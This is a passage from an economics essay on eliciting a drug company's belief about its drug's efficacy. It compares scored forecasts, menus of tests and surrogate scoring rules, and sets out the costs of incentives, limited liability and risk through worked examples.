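w = (r − 0.05) / 0.75.

For example, a forecast of 20% implies that w is also 20%. The regulator can then work out that this drug, if it passes, has a 20% chance of being useless.

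A menu with a contract for every belief also reveals a company's exact belief, but it may not cover the most confident companies. When the market fixes the reward, the earlier menu for an effect size of 1 only covers beliefs up to 57%. A scored forecast keeps the test fixed, so the regulator can tell a company that believes 80% from one that believes 90%.

A regulator's mistake about the power of its test also does less harm with a scored forecast than with a menu of tests. Suppose working drugs pass 60% of the time, and the company knows this but the regulator assumes 80%. If the company believes its drug has a 50% chance of working, it honestly forecasts a 32.5% chance of passing, and the regulator infers a belief of 37%. The forecast is still honest, so the regulator can correct its inference later if it learns the true power. In a menu of tests, the regulator uses the power to set the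 rewards and fees, so the same mistake can lead the company to choose a contract meant for a different belief.

### The price of a noisy trial

Suppose the regulator could observe whether the drug works and paid the company by a quadratic rule with a maximum of K. Overstating or understating w by d would cost the company Kd² on average. If the regulator scores a forecast of the trial instead, the same misreport moves r by only 0.75d. The cost falls to

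K × (0.75d)² = 0.5625Kd².

To restore the incentive, the regulator has to multiply K by about 1.8. For example, a ten-point misreport costs the company $100,000 if K is $10 million and the regulator scores the true state. If the regulator scores the trial result, K has to be $17.8 million for the misreport to cost the same amount.

The general multiplier is 1/(power − level)², so it depends heavily on the test. Under the strictest test in the worked menu, a working drug passes only 4.8 percentage points more often than a useless one. Eliciting w from a forecast of that test's result would take a K more than 400 times larger, because both confident and doubtful companies should forecast almost certain failure.

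Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, approach the problem from the other side. They start with the payments that the principal would like to make if she could see the truth, and adjust them for the known error rates of a noisy signal. Call these payments S₁ if the drug works and S₀ if it does not. The trial in the running example misses 20% of working drugs and passes 5% of useless ones, so their formula gives

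(0.95 × S₁ − 0.20 × S₀) / 0.75 if the drug passes

(0.80 × S₀ − 0.05 × S₁) / 0.75 if it fails.

A working drug passes 80% of the time, and averaging the two payments with those odds gives exactly S₁. The same calculation for a useless drug gives S₀. The company therefore has the same incentives as if the regulator could see whether the drug works.

Dividing by 0.75 makes the difference between the two payments a third larger, which adds risk. For the quadratic rule, this method is equivalent to using the larger K, because the payments differ only by an amount that does not depend on the report. The multiplier of 1.8 slightly overstates the burden. No company has reason to forecast below 5% or above 80%, so the regulator can trim the payments and cap them at about 1.5K.

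Liu and Chen also show that a principal can estimate unknown error rates by giving each of many similar questions to three people and checking how often their answers agree. This could work for labelling images, but a regulator with a single new drug has no such set of questions.

### Equal value functions leave equal rents

Papireddygari and Waggoner observe that any menu of contracts based on an observable outcome is equivalent to a proper scoring rule for that outcome, once the principal removes the contracts that nobody would choose. Conversely, a scored forecast is a menu in which every contract uses the same test, because each forecast r comes with one payment for a pass and another for a failure, which amount to a reward and a fee. In the menus of Shi and colleagues, the test's threshold also varies between contracts.

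The value function V(w) is the agent's expected payoff, so two schemes with the same V(w) leave a risk-neutral company the same expected surplus. Under a similar result in auction theory, called revenue equivalence, two auctions raise the same average revenue if they allocate the goods the same way and leave the weakest bidder equally well off. Frongillo and Kash note that their convex framework also covers this result.

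The table compares three schemes under the value function V(w) = 10w², in millions of dollars. The first, a score on the true state, is only a benchmark because the regulator cannot observe that state. All amounts include any fee.

| Belief w | Scheme | Chance of the higher payoff | Higher payoff | Lower payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Score on the true state | 20% | 3.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
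| 0.2 | Scored forecast of the 5% test | 20% | 4.7 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | Menu of tests | 1.4% | 82 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | Score on the true state | 50% | 7.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | Scored forecast of the 5% test | 42.5% | 10.2 | −3.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | Menu of tests | 35.1% | 21 | −7.5 | 2.5 |

The payments have the same average but differ in risk. For the company with a belief of 0.5, the standard deviation of the payoff is $5 million under the score on the true state, $6.6 million under the scored forecast and $13.6 million under the menu. A risk-averse company would prefer the scored forecast to the menu, so a regulator would have to leave such companies more money under the menu to get them to take part.

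The menu is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it uses the weaker trial from the worked menu and because its tests are stricter for doubtful companies. We can separate the two effects by scoring a forecast on that weaker trial, with a single test at the 31% level. For the company with a belief of 0.2, a pass would then have to pay $10.4 million more than a failure, compared with $83 million under the menu. Most of the extra risk for doubtful companies therefore comes from the strict test.

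### Is elicitation through a menu free?

Shi and colleagues say that a regulator can elicit beliefs essentially "for free", because it can make the screening cost as small as it likes. This is true in their model, but a strictly proper scoring rule that pays at most one cent also elicits beliefs at almost no cost.

In *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) model a portfolio manager who pays an analyst for research. Since a tiny share of a strictly proper scoring rule is enough to secure honesty, they take honesty for granted and focus on the cost of getting the analyst to work.

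In both cases, honesty costs little to elicit because the incentive to be honest is weak. Under a menu, the incentive shrinks in step with the screening cost. Shi and colleagues illustrate their result with four menus built around a base contract that pays a reward of 100. If the reward is $100 million, the screening cost for a company with a belief of 0.5 is about $177,000 under the most curved menu and $1,800 under the flattest. Under each menu, the company expects to gain that same amount by choosing its own contract over the base one.

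For a menu with an evenly curved value function and a lowest belief of 0.2, the trade-off is as follows.

| Cost to a company of a ten-point misreport | Screening cost for a company at 0.5 |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $9,000 |
| $100,000 | $0.9 million |
| $1 million | $9 million |

The screening cost for this company is always nine times the cost of a ten-point misreport, because its belief is 30 points above the lowest one and both costs are proportional to the square of the distance. A quadratic rule that pays for improvement on a 20% forecast gives the same table.

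The menus of Ramdas link profit and honesty in the same way. In the earlier example with a true effect of 1, an honest company earns $1.4 million on average, and a company that claims an effect of 2 forfeits all of it. Cutting η to a tenth reduces both the profit and the amount forfeited to $0.14 million. The principal also can't strengthen the incentive by raising η above 1, because a payment could then be negative.

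A cheap menu can still strongly discourage exaggeration if the regulator knows that companies' beliefs fall into separate groups. Suppose every company thinks its drug has either a 20% or a 50% chance of working. The regulator can raise the loose test's reward to $57 million and its fee to $18.8 million. The confident company still prefers this contract to the strict one, by only $9,000, but a doubtful company that chose it would lose $4.8 million on average. If the confident company carelessly picks the strict test, the regulator may miss a working drug, but it does not approve more useless ones.

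This stops being cheap if some companies are more confident than expected. A company with a 60% belief would earn $1.6 million more from the loose contract than from the strict one. A scoring rule can use the same method by offering most of its tickets at one price, as the V-shaped rule does, so this isn't an advantage of tests either.

Without such separate groups, an outside interest can easily outweigh a weak incentive. Suppose investors take a company's choice of the loose test as a sign of confidence, and this adds 0.01% to the value of a $1 billion company. The company gains $100,000, far more than the $9,000 that a doubtful company loses by choosing the loose contract in the nearly free menu. The laboratory evidence suggests that some people would choose wrongly even without an outside interest, since many participants misreported when doing so cost them only a few cents.

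### Who pays, and what keeps useless drugs out

The single test costs the regulator nothing because patients and insurers pay the reward. The regulator pays for a forecast from its own budget, unless it charges companies to take part.

Limited liability rules out such charges, which creates a further problem in the drug case. Suppose the regulator is never allowed to charge for a forecast and wants a ten-point misreport of w to cost the company $100,000. Even the cheapest evenly curved rule then pays a company that reports w = 0 about $11.3 million if its drug fails and nothing if it passes.

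A company with a useless drug would collect $10.8 million on average under this rule. In the running example, the company would otherwise lose $5 million by running a trial, so the forecast payment would leave it with a profit of $5.8 million. This would pay companies to test drugs they know are useless. To prevent this, the regulator has to cut the incentive for honesty by more than half or charge a fee.

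There may be even less room for such payments when the approval standard is loose. Bates and colleagues consider a simplified accelerated pathway in which a company runs two trials and needs only one to succeed. A useless drug passes 4.94% of the time. If the trials cost $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, a company with a useless drug loses only about $0.6 million on average, so a forecast payment of $1 million would make the trials profitable. They describe this standard as looser than the Food and Drug Administration's usual practice, but note that the agency approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after one significant trial and one insignificant one.

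The single test and the menu keep useless drugs out because companies can lose money. If a public body paid for the trial and charged no fee, a company with a useless drug would have a 5% chance at the reward at no cost. Strict limited liability would therefore remove the deterrent. A company that pays for its own trial in effect pays an entry fee, although the money goes to whoever runs the trial, not the regulator.

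### When the report changes the test

The regulator wants to know a company's belief in order to act on it, which gives a menu a clear advantage. A risk-neutral company has no reason to lie if the regulator never uses its forecast, but it has a large stake in what it reports if the forecast determines which test it faces.

Suppose approval is worth $100 million, and the regulator gives a strict test to companies that report a belief of 20% and a loose one to those that report 50%. With the tests from the worked menu, a company that believes 20% gains $23.2 million by reporting 50%, because the loose test is much easier to pass. Even if the regulator could score reports against the true state, it would need a quadratic rule with a maximum payment of about $258 million to make this lie unprofitable.

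If these are the only two beliefs, a menu can solve the problem with a fee between $24.6 million and $33.7 million for the looser test. The regulator could instead deduct the value of the looser test from the forecast payment, as Boutilier's compensation rules do, but that deduction is a fee for the looser test and would turn the scored forecast into a menu.

The looser test is also valuable in itself, because in the market-funded menu it raises the expected revenue of a company with a belief of 0.5 by $32.3 million. The company keeps $4.4 million of this and the regulator collects the rest in higher fees. Shi and colleagues call such a menu Pareto-improving, meaning that someone gains and nobody loses.

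That description covers only the regulator and the company. Patients and insurers pay the extra $32.3 million. Out of 1,000 such drugs, the number of working ones approved rises from 26 to 264, and the number of useless ones from 2 to 88. Patients gain if the additional working drugs are worth more to them than the prices of all the additional drugs plus the harm done by the useless ones. The regulator makes that judgement when it sets the cap on useless approvals at 25%.

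### Asking for the belief as well as the outcome

Chen and colleagues compare contracts that pay based only on the outcome with contracts that also ask for the agent's belief. They show that the best contract that asks for the belief earns the principal at least as much as the best one that doesn't. The intuition is that she can always ignore the answer. The answer is useful when she has to act before she sees the outcome, as when a portfolio manager must decide whether to buy a stock.

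This result compares the best contract of each kind, so a badly designed forecast payment, such as the one that attracts useless drugs, can still do worse than a single test. In the model, the principal eventually observes the state, but a drug regulator may never do so.

Asking for a belief helps only if the agent knows something that the principal does not. Papireddygari and Waggoner consider an agent who has no private information but chooses an action that the principal can't see. In that case, offering a menu of contracts is never better for the principal than offering a single well-chosen one.

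The principal also has to know enough to find the best contract. Chen and colleagues study a principal who starts without knowing the agent's costs and learns by trying different scoring rules over many rounds. With their method, her average loss per round compared with the best rule falls roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds. She must see how much effort the agent chose and start with a set of rules that together induce every level of effort. They prove that without that starting set, any learning method can leave her losing a fixed amount per round on average, however long she continues.
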